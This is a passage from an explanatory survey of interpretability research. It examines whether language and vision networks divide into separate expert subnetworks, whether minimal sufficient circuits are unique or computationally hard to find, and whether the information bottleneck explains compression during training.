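Most of the other vision models gave similar results, except the ResNet family, where none of the maps retrieved style well. In language models, a general linear map also separated grammar from meaning much better than a permutation. In one model, the nearest neighbour in the meaning block was a grammatical match only 6% as often as the nearest neighbour in the grammar block after a general linear map, compared with 67% after a permutation. Meaning was harder to isolate, and searching the grammar block still returned about a third as many paraphrases as searching the meaning block.

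These tests show that a simple readout can recover the two properties separately, but not that the network uses them separately. If a layer stored an image's style in directions that no later layer uses, the style block could pass the retrieval test perfectly, but ablating it would not change the output. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest removing the content block to see whether it harms object recognition while leaving texture judgements intact. They found that the style block better predicted activity in early visual areas of the brain, while the content block did better in higher areas. That supports their interpretation of the blocks but is not evidence about how the models use them.

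A separate direction for a task also does not give us a smaller network. A rotation usually makes every new coordinate depend on every neuron, so running task A still requires all of them. Keeping only task A's coordinates does not avoid this, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's whole input. For instance, if two tasks each contribute 1 to a neuron's input, the neuron outputs tanh(2) ≈ 0.96, whereas computing the tasks separately and adding the results would give tanh(1) + tanh(1) ≈ 1.52. Directions are useful for switching off or adjusting a function in a running network, but only the permutation level produces a subnetwork that can run with fewer neurons.

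### Neurons that are cleaner than expected

The finding that permutations fail appears to conflict with recent evidence that most neurons are interpretable. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function and about 7% have two related functions, leaving 2 to 4% unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

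Some of this difference comes from better tools, and some from how researchers decide what counts as one job. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations a researcher includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. Many apparently unrelated jobs may come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts responding during training to things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself". That last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the neuron's triggers look arbitrary unless we know this history.

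A more systematic study by Tigges and colleagues supports this picture. They wrote a short description of each neuron's function and gave it to another model, which could then distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. They also replaced strong activations with ones simulated from the descriptions, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neurons. But these results apply mainly to the strongest few per cent of activations at either extreme, where neurons have most of their influence, and some neurons were still polysemantic.

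The conflict with the retrieval tests is smaller than it first appears, because the two groups define a neuron differently. Tigges and colleagues study the hidden neurons inside the feed-forward layers, each of which has its own nonlinear activation. For the vision and language models, Saha and colleagues by default treat each coordinate of the second-to-last layer's output, averaged over positions, as a neuron. Each coordinate sums contributions from many hidden neurons and attention heads, so there is less reason to expect it to have one meaning.

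Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues for the same distinction and expects a transformer near its full capacity to have something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the feed-forward neurons. The stream has the greater need for compression because all layers write to it, and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If this is right, researchers should look for directions in the stream and for single neurons in the feed-forward layers. The tanh networks remain an exception to clean neurons, because the permutation test there did use the units to which the nonlinear function applies.

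Older vision networks may be another exception. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that neurons explain AlexNet less well than principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most. Cammarata would probably attribute this to architecture. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, another early vision network, were interpretable at first, but 99 to 100% were easy to interpret after design changes that left its size and training data the same. It is therefore risky to generalise from one old network in either direction.

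In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated one of Tigges and colleagues' measurements on 23 open models, keeping the fewest neurons per token that held the rise in loss to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as model size increased, which is still well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues found in the routed experts of one mixture-of-experts model. But the number of neurons needed per token grew about twentyfold from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest. These measurements don't test whether each neuron has one job.

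### Why one job can serve many tasks

Even if every neuron had exactly one function, tasks could share most of their neurons. Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and the context determines only how much of that vector it adds. The network can use the same neuron for any task that requires this vector.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls who wrote the fourth Gospel. These contexts are unrelated, so anyone who looked only at what makes the neuron fire would call it polysemantic. An automated description of when it fires does not mention "John". However, the neuron has the same effect on the output in both contexts.

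The "John" neuron is like neurons 3 and 4 in the ten-neuron example. If answers about computer security and the Bible both depend on it, the experts for those two subjects must share it, no matter how cleanly it represents "John".

A neuron with two unrelated jobs can still belong to a single expert. For example, a neuron that detects both closing brackets and error messages can belong to a programming expert if both occur only in programming. Clean neurons, which each do one job, are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for separate experts. Separation depends on whether the domains a researcher wants to separate need the same neurons.

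In real models, facts seem to depend on many shared neurons of this kind. When Shone and Dunlap made a model get a fact wrong, most of the neurons they had to change represented concepts related to that fact. A concept such as a city or a first name is probably related to many other facts. They also report that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining, so a model can learn a new behaviour without building new parts for it.

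The Standing Committee may be the same phenomenon on a larger scale. An expert that processes words such as "the" and "in" has a well-defined function but is active in all nine domains. Such experts would produce high overlap between domains even if every part of the network were easy to interpret.

Narrow tasks might overlap less in larger networks. Cammarata trained versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that small ones have broad neurons, such as one for all cars, while large ones have separate neurons for many kinds of car. A neuron for one kind of car serves fewer tasks than a neuron for all cars. The "John" neuron probably wouldn't split this way, because a model gains little from learning to produce the same name separately for every subject.

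## Is the smallest sufficient subcircuit unique, and can it be found?

The overlap between two tasks is well defined only if each task has a unique subcircuit, and even very simple networks can fail this condition. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the network outputs X. If a researcher ablates either part by setting it to zero, the other still gives the right answer. {A} and {B} are therefore both sufficient, and each has just one part, so the researcher can't choose between them by preferring the smaller circuit. Nor can the researcher use any other rule that treats A and B alike, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged.

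The answer changes if the test also includes interventions on single parts. The table shows the output of the full network and of each circuit when a researcher sets A or B to a fixed value. Setting a part has no effect in a circuit where that part is already ablated.

| Intervention | Full network | Only A kept | Only B kept | Both kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | X | X | X | X |
| set A to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
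| set A to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| set B to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| set B to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both parts matches the full network in every row. These tests therefore give a unique answer, but it is the largest circuit instead of the smallest, because they identify all the parts that can affect the output rather than just enough parts to reproduce it. In larger networks, redundant paths may depend on the context, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish them.

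### Four senses of "minimal"

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* illustrates the four senses of the word with a network that has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six parts. Part 1 outputs $x_2$, parts 2 and 3 output $x_1$, parts 4 and 5 output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and part 6 always outputs 0. Here $\oplus$ is exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six outputs with XOR. Anything XORed with itself is 0, so parts 2 and 3 cancel, as do parts 4 and 5, and the result is $x_2$. An ablated part contributes 0.

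| Sense | Requirement for a sufficient circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing at least one of its parts breaks it | parts 1–6 |
| locally minimal | removing any single part breaks it | parts 1–5 |
| subset-minimal | no smaller circuit inside it is sufficient | parts 2 and 4 |
| cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit anywhere is sufficient | part 1 |

Quasi-minimality is such a weak condition that the whole network meets it. A locally minimal circuit can also be much larger than necessary. A greedy search that tries deleting each part in order deletes only part 6, leaving a circuit five times as large as necessary. Removing any one of the remaining parts breaks this circuit, even though it still works when parts 2 to 5 are removed together.

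Four pairs are subset-minimal, each combining part 2 or 3 with part 4 or 5. None of them contains part 1, so a subset-minimal circuit doesn't have to share any parts with the smallest one. The cardinally minimal circuit is unique here, but the network with two copies of X has two, so even the strictest sense of minimality doesn't guarantee a unique circuit.

The greedy search fails because adding a part can break a working circuit. Here, part 1 is sufficient, but parts 1 and 2 together are not. Monotonicity is the property that adding parts never breaks a working circuit. If it held, one greedy pass would always end at a subset-minimal circuit. The string-edit circuits that Mondorf and colleagues combined also lacked this property. VPD's adversarial ablation is meant to ensure it.

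### What a search can certify

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* replaces the usual test of sufficiency on a sample of inputs with a proof. It joins the circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input. A verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's output, then checks that the two outputs stay within a tolerance of each other for every input in a small region around the given images.

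A similar proof can cover the ablation by showing that the circuit works with every set of replacement activations that inputs from a given region can produce. Under certain conditions, requiring both proofs makes the test monotonic. Restoring an ablated part then can't break the circuit, roughly because the proof already covers the activation that part gets back.

The method also gives a lower bound on circuit size by finding blocking sets, which are groups of parts whose removal breaks every sufficient circuit. A sufficient circuit must therefore contain at least one part from each blocking set. In the network with two copies of X, {A, B} is a blocking set, so every sufficient circuit must contain A or B, and the lower bound is one part. If a sufficient circuit meets the bound, no smaller one exists, and some of the circuits from the greedy search did meet it.

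The networks were small image classifiers from a verification competition. The parts were neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other images. Each circuit covered one batch of images.

| Images | Size, sampled test | Share that hold up across the region | Size, certified | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
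| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (taxiways) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Sampled tests took less than a second, but most of the resulting circuits failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits never failed there and were only slightly larger. But even the largest circuits in these experiments averaged only about 66 filters, and current verifiers can't handle the most capable models. A certificate also covers only the regions around a few images, not a whole task, and it doesn't rule out other circuits that are just as good.

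### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

Some of the difficulty is inherent in the problem. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) classifies many circuit searches in feed-forward networks by their computational complexity. It treats neurons as the parts and uses zero ablation to test sufficiency. It distinguishes circuits that must match the network on a given input from circuits that must match it on all possible inputs.

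| What to find | One given input | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| a sufficient circuit with at most $k$ neurons | NP-complete | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| the number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
| at most $k$ neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| at most $k$ neurons that include one from every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | polynomial time | unknown |

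An NP-complete problem can be solved in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network if and only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has disproved. A computer can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but checking it on all inputs is itself a hard search. This puts the all-inputs problem in the class $\Sigma_2^p$, which is thought to be harder than NP. Counting the circuits (#P) is also thought to be harder than finding one.

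The search remains hard even when it is limited to small circuits. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose 10 neurons from 1,000, and Adolfi and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm avoids this kind of growth in general, even for shallow networks. They also rule out efficient algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum, or arbitrarily close to it in proportion.

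Quasi-minimal circuits, which work but contain at least one neuron whose removal breaks them, are comparatively easy to find. Suppose a researcher deletes a network's neurons one after another. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at least one deletion must break it. The researcher can find such a deletion by testing the midpoint of the sequence, then repeatedly testing the midpoint of whichever half starts with a working network and ends with a broken one. This takes about ten tests for 1,000 neurons. The circuit just before that deletion is quasi-minimal, though it may still contain many unnecessary parts. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that greedy methods such as ACDC sometimes give useful results because they are well suited to finding circuits of this kind.

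The hardness results are about the worst case, so they do not show that every trained network is hard to search. Engineers routinely solve large instances of some NP-complete problems, and a researcher could translate the search for a circuit on one input into such a problem and use existing solvers. Trained networks might also have structure that makes the search easier. Redundancy, for example, would give a heuristic more working circuits to find, though it would also make the result less likely to be unique. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far are evidence against such helpful structure. But their proofs concern exact agreement with the network and circuits of bounded size, and an engineer may accept a small loss of accuracy and a circuit that is small without meeting a strict size limit.

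### How many circuits one network can have

A computer can test every circuit in a tiny network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) did this for a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, and found 85 circuits that computed it perfectly on the validation data. Each circuit had, on average, 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates, for a total of about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

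The 85 circuits include some with unnecessary parts, so some circuits contain others and the 85 are not all independent ways to compute XOR. But Méloux and colleagues report that preferring sparser circuits did not single out one explanation.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. These counts are underestimates because the researchers left out circuits that kept more than about 70% of the network.

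Training on more tasks had the opposite effect. With three neurons per layer, the number of explanations fell significantly as the number of logic gates that the network had to compute rose from one to four, and did not change significantly after that. One likely reason is that a network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity for duplicates. Large language models have far more neurons and perform far more tasks, so we can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger in those models.

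Méloux and colleagues tested a slightly more realistic case by training a network to tell images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. It had two hidden layers of 128 neurons, followed by three layers of three neurons. They searched only the last three layers and found 3,209 working circuits. Each also works when joined to all the earlier layers, so the full network has at least that many. Multiple working circuits can therefore exist even with realistic inputs, but the part they searched was tiny.

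Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits in language models as well. Suppose a circuit's output is roughly the sum of its edges' contributions. Twenty edges have about a million subsets. If every sum lies between 0 and 10 and differences below 0.01 don't matter, there are about 1,000 distinguishable sums, so an average of about 1,000 subsets share each one. When the model's answer leads the alternatives by a clear margin, subsets with nearly equal sums all give that answer. From assumptions of this kind, Chen and colleagues prove that a task can have several sufficient circuits with low overlap.

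In a real model, the sums are vectors that must agree on every input in the task, which makes coincidences rarer, but there are also vastly more subsets. Because two circuits may agree by numerical coincidence, low overlap between them doesn't necessarily mean that training produced two separate mechanisms.

### Working circuits in random weights

A mask can extract a working subnetwork even from an untrained network. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) describe such subnetworks, known as supermasks, as a reason for caution about their own method. They used masks that kept 5% of a network's weights to find which part of the network recognised which of two handwritten digits.

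In a random network, the search for the mask creates a digit recogniser rather than discovering an existing one, because choosing which of $n$ weights to keep can store up to $n$ bits of information about the task. A sufficient subcircuit is therefore weak evidence that the original network had an expert for the task, especially when the mask covers millions of single weights instead of a few hundred attention heads.

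The remedy is to run the same search on random weights and compare. Béna and Goodman did this and found that masks worked substantially better on trained networks, so training had contributed something that the search alone could not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a statistical test. If $b$ out of $B$ randomised networks do at least as well as the trained one, then

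$$p = \frac{1+b}{B+1}$$

Twenty randomised networks are enough for a significant result, since $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them matches the trained network. The paper applied this test to simple classifiers that read the sentiment of a film review from BERT's activations. The classifiers did better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but not significantly better than on randomised copies at any layer.

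Many circuit studies compare their result with random circuits of the same size in the trained network. This test is much easier to pass, because nobody has optimised the random circuits for the task.

### Different circuits in language models

Two studies from 2026 reached nearly opposite conclusions about language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used a task in which a model must copy a token from earlier in the prompt. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control. They ran ACDC three times for each of the five conditions in each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

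In the largest model, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.37, and those from the same band 0.39. But edges found in only one band improved performance in the other bands 81 to 97% as much as in their own. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. They conclude that the algorithm picks from many equivalent circuits for the same computation.

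To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where ablation had confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests found different computations. This makes the negative result for frequency bands more convincing.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the method, searching GPT-2 for indirect object identification circuits with 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published implementations. The combinations differed in the search objective, form of ablation, source of replacement activations, evaluation metric, threshold, prompt wording and random sample. About half of the combinations gave a circuit that met the threshold.

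| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five Pythia models, 70 million to 1.4 billion weights | GPT-2, 124 million weights |
| Search method | ACDC | rankings of edges based on gradients |
| Circuits compared | 75 | 7,561 |
| Typical Jaccard overlap | 0.37–0.79 (averages by model) | 0.04 (median pair) |
| Test of function | accuracy on other bands, swapped activations | agreement on which examples are correct |
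| Result | interchangeable | almost no agreement beyond chance |

The result in Mahale's last row is a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. Kappa compares the share of examples on which two circuits are both right or both wrong, $p_o$, with the share expected by chance, $p_e$:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Mahale's circuits agreed on 60% of examples, but nearly all of this agreement came from their similar accuracy.

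Mahale takes this as proof that the circuits are not interchangeable, but many of them could not do the task. A third had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits averaged 51% accuracy, about chance for a choice between two names. Low agreement is unsurprising between circuits that perform at chance. Two good experts can also have a low kappa. If each is right on 95% of examples and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on 90.5% and kappa is 0. Unrelated mistakes in accurate circuits are still some evidence against a single mechanism, since we would expect circuits that share a mechanism to fail on the same examples.

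The search method may explain much of the conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that, in the models with more than 160 million weights, circuits from ACDC kept 79 to 99% of the original accuracy on the copying task, while circuits of the same size from a gradient-based method kept only 2 to 15%. Gradient-based methods score each edge separately, so they can select edges that don't connect. Mahale may therefore have compared many poor circuits, while the other study compared good circuits that all came from one algorithm with one form of ablation.

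A decisive experiment would use several search methods and forms of ablation on the same tasks, and keep only circuits that pass the same sufficiency test. It would then check whether those circuits make the same mistakes as each other and as the full model, on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and whether their activations are interchangeable. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, one of the models in the other study. The replication keeps the same task and search methods, so it would mainly test whether the result depends on the model.

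### Every subset of a group of neurons

In Cammarata's essay, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". In a third study, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for similar effects with groups of 12 neurons in three models of 1 to 1.7 billion weights, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each group to see how much of the group was necessary.

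Each question required two steps, as in "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz set the 12 neurons to the activations they had on the first step alone, where the right answer is "Simba". In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the answer to the first step. Random groups of 12 neurons never had this effect.

The smallest subset of neurons that changed the model's answer had between one and eight neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This was more common when the model had only a small preference for its original answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had a large one (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cut-off between small and large preferences after seeing some of the data, so this pattern needs confirmation.

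These subsets can change an answer but could not produce it alone, as a sufficient subcircuit must. The study therefore supports the claim that causal explanations are often not unique, but it doesn't measure how many experts a task has. Its pattern also fits Chen and colleagues' argument that a large margin gives more circuits that preserve the answer. By the same logic, a large margin should leave fewer interventions that can change the answer.

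### How the ablation and the metric affect the answer

In another experiment, Yavuz found 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed important for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model needed this constant contribution, but the neurons showed no sign of carrying information about any particular city. A mask trained with zero ablation would tend to include them in the expert, while one trained with resampling would tend to leave them out.

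Researchers can also disagree about what keeping a circuit means. *Edge-level* evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected, while *source-level* evaluation keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge, including edges that the search removed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, source-level evaluation raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. In the same paper, edges found in one band helped slightly more in that band than elsewhere under resampling ablation, but the advantage was not significant under mean ablation and practically vanished under zero ablation.

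Mahale measured the combined effect of such choices by giving each circuit a short description, such as "mostly in early layers, widely distributed". Two randomly chosen combinations of settings gave different descriptions 73% of the time. In the most common description, the circuit was mainly in early layers, and in the second most common it was in late layers. Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement the most, to 59%, while fixing the form of ablation reduced it only to 70%.

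Much of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Among circuits of the same size, descriptions of the layers alone differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. The metrics also accepted very different sets of circuits. One based on sufficiency rejected 78% of the settings, while one called comprehensiveness, a term that usually refers to the damage done by removing the selected parts, rejected only 0.3%. The low threshold for comprehensiveness probably explains why the comparison included so many circuits that could not do the task alone.

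### When any working circuit will do

Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position that an explanation doesn't need to be unique if it lets people predict or control the network's behaviour. This is convincing for someone who wants a narrow model that takes little compute to run. The extracted circuit is the system that will run, so it makes no difference whether the original network had other circuits for the same task. Any of the 85 circuits would work as an XOR calculator. How the circuit handles inputs outside the test set matters more, and having several candidates helps because an engineer can keep the most robust one.

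The argument fails when the goal is to remove a skill. Deleting A from the network with two copies of X leaves B, so the network still works. Reliable removal requires deleting a set of parts that includes at least one from every sufficient circuit. Finding such a set is among the searches that Adolfi and colleagues show to be NP-hard.

A working circuit is also not enough for an audit. Mahale's study concerns the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. If one competent analyst can place a behaviour in early layers and another can place it in late layers, neither account is reliable evidence of how the original system reached its decision. If a company deploys the extracted circuit itself, an auditor could still examine it, because the explanation would then concern the system in use.

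Because the smallest sufficient subcircuit isn't always unique, the overlap between two tasks' circuits may not show whether a network divides into separate experts. Two circuits for the same task can overlap very little, so low overlap between circuits for different tasks doesn't show that the tasks use different mechanisms. A different choice of circuits might also share fewer parts, so high overlap doesn't rule out a division. If two tasks both need X, one expert can use A and the other B, even though a search that returned A for both would show complete overlap. In the ten-neuron example, neurons 3 and 4 have no such substitutes, so they still rule out a division.

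## Does the information bottleneck pick out expert subnetworks?

A search for the smallest subcircuit measures size by counting parts, and several candidates can tie for smallest. The information bottleneck instead measures size by how much a representation reveals about the input. Researchers have used it to search for the circuit behind a task and to explain what training does to a network. If training follows this principle, that might also explain why a network would contain experts.

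### Keeping only what predicts the answer

Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X|Z)$$

Here $H(X)$, the entropy of $X$, is the uncertainty about $X$ before learning $Z$, and $H(X|Z)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The usual unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A word drawn at random from a list of four has an entropy of two bits, and learning which half of the list it came from provides one bit.

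Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to compress an input $X$ while keeping what predicts a target $Y$. The objective is

$$\min_{p(z|x)} \; I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

where $Z$ is the compressed representation and $p(z|x)$ is the rule, possibly a random one, that turns each input into a representation. $I(X;Z)$ is what the representation reveals about the input, and $I(Z;Y)$ is what it reveals about the target. The constant $\beta$ sets how many bits about the input it is worth keeping to gain one bit about the target.

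Suppose $X$ is "king", "queen", "kings" or "queens" with equal probability, and $Y$ is the verb that follows, "is" or "are".

| What $Z$ keeps | $I(X;Z)$ | $I(Z;Y)$ | Objective, $\beta = 2$ | Objective, $\beta = ½$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the whole word | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| singular or plural | 1 | 1 | **−1** | 0.5 |
| male or female | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

With $\beta = 2$, the best representation keeps number and drops gender. With $\beta = 1/2$, one bit about the verb counts for less than one bit about the word, so the best representation keeps nothing.

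The argument for using the information bottleneck to find circuits is that both problems trade off sufficiency against minimality. A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything in $X$ that predicts $Y$, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. A minimal sufficient subcircuit likewise keeps the network's performance on a task and leaves out whatever the task doesn't need. In principle, measuring information also has an advantage over counting parts. A neuron with the same activation on every input carries no information, so a search that penalizes information would not penalize including that neuron.

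However, $Z$ is a description of the input, while a circuit is a set of parts that compute something.

### IBCircuit: a search with learned noise

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, turned the analogy into a method. The network's weights stay frozen, and each part $i$ passes on a mixture of its activation $h_i$ and random noise:

$$\hat h_i = \lambda_i h_i + (1-\lambda_i)\,\epsilon_i$$

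The noise $\epsilon_i$ has the same mean and variance as the part's activation over a batch of examples. The learned weight $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, is the gate described in the section on subcircuits. Because the ablation value here is noise, the search does not need altered prompts written for each task. The parts can be attention heads or edges.

To apply the bottleneck, Bian and colleagues replace the input $X$ with the activity of the full network and the representation $Z$ with the circuit. Nobody can compute the two information terms exactly, so they minimise a bound:

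$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} D_{\text{KL}}\big(y^{(j)}\,\|\,y_c^{(j)}\big) + \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[q(\mathcal C|\mathcal G)\,\|\,p(\mathcal C)\big]$$

The first term measures how far the noisy network's predictions $y_c$ are from the original predictions $y$, averaged over $N$ examples. The second term measures how distinguishable the noisy activations, $q(\mathcal C|\mathcal G)$, are from pure noise, $p(\mathcal C)$. Raising $\alpha$ gives smaller circuits, so it has the opposite effect to raising $\beta$ above, which keeps more information.

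Let $r_i$ be the number of standard deviations by which a part's activation differs from its average over the batch. The noise term for that part is then

$$\tfrac12\lambda_i^2\,(1+r_i^2) - \lambda_i - \ln(1-\lambda_i)$$

Over the whole batch, $r_i^2$ averages exactly 1, and the formula simplifies to

$$-\ln(1-\lambda_i) - \lambda_i(1-\lambda_i)$$

This is 0 when $\lambda_i$ is 0, 0.44 when it is 0.5, 2.2 when it is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.99. It depends only on $\lambda_i$, so the penalty is the same for a head that carries a great deal of information as for a head that carries very little. The method therefore loses the theoretical advantage over counting parts, and its penalty is closer to an ordinary size penalty with an unusual curve. (The paper's formula for the total over all parts does not follow from the one for a single part, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number.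 That leaves some doubt about which version the experiments used.)

After training, the researchers rank the parts by $\lambda_i$ and keep as many of the top ones as they want. They test this circuit by replacing the activations of all the other parts with activations from altered prompts, so the evaluation still requires altered prompts even though the search does not.

They tested this on GPT-2 with two tasks, indirect object identification and Greater-Than. In Greater-Than, the prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and the model should continue with a number above 41.

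| Test | Indirect object identification | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| recovering the heads in published circuits | better than earlier methods | worse than ACDC |
| performance with few heads | better than earlier methods | worse than ACDC |
| performance with many heads | worse than earlier methods above 90 heads | similar to ACDC above 70 heads |
| performance with few edges | better than ACDC and attribution patching | better than ACDC and attribution patching |

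In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights), IBCircuit also outperformed attribution patching on indirect object identification when the circuit kept 30,000 to 70,000 of the model's 2.2 million edges. But the edge comparisons did not include Edge Pruning, a learned mask that had already beaten both ACDC and attribution patching on this task, so the advantage may come from learning all the gates together rather than from the bottleneck.

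Bian and colleagues also removed each term of the objective in turn. Removing the noise penalty made the method only slightly worse at recovering the published circuit for indirect object identification, while removing the term that matches the original predictions made it much worse. The best evidence for the penalty comes from the Greater-Than task, where replacing it with a standard size penalty clearly hurt circuits of more than about 20 heads. This is one task in one small model, but it suggests the form of the penalty matters.

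### Does ordinary training compress information?

IBCircuit imposes a bottleneck on a network after training. In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) went further and proposed that training itself moves each layer towards the best trade-off between compression and prediction. If so, a network would discard the information its task did not require, without a separate search to identify it.

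*Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) estimated how much information each layer carried about the input and the correct class in small networks that sorted 4,096 possible inputs into two classes. The neurons used tanh, so their activations lay between −1 and 1. To estimate mutual information, the paper divided this range into 30 bins and recorded only which bin each activation fell into. For the first few hundred passes through the data, the layers gained information about the correct class. For thousands of passes after that, they lost information about the input.

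Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this compression to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using a small sample of the data at a time. They also argued that compression largely explains why deep networks generalise to new examples. One of their own results complicated this account: when they trained on only 5% of the inputs, the network also lost much of the information about the correct class during the compression phase.

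In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the result and then replaced tanh with ReLU. The compression phase disappeared, yet the networks still generalised well. A single neuron with output $f(wx)$ shows why the activation function matters. Suppose $x$ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the output is sorted into bins $1/15$ wide, the width when 30 bins cover the range of tanh.

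| Weight $w$ | Estimated information, tanh | Estimated information, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1 | 2 bits | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | 1 bit | 1.5 bits |

As the weight grows, the estimate for tanh rises and then falls. It falls because tanh(3) ≈ 0.995 and tanh(6) ≈ 0.99999 land in the same bin, while the ReLU outputs, 3 and 6, stay in separate bins. The tanh neuron's exact output still differs for all four inputs at every weight in the table, so the neuron always carries two bits, even when the estimate changes.

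Saxe and colleagues also found compression when they computed each update from the whole dataset, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it. Compression did not guarantee generalisation either, since tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed and still overfitted. One of their experiments does support part of the original idea, because it shows that a network can discard irrelevant information without any overall compression. They trained a linear network on 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones. Its information about the useless inputs rose and then fell, while its information about the input as a whole did not fall. This happened while the network was fitting the data, not in a later phase.

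The problem with the estimates is general. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that a network without internal randomness can encode information about its input in arbitrarily small differences between activations. If the inputs are continuous and the activation function is strictly increasing, as tanh is, the mutual information is infinite. If there are finitely many inputs, it equals the entropy of the input for almost any choice of weights, so training cannot compress it. In the 2017 experiment that entropy is 12 bits, and the estimates approach this value as the bins shrink.

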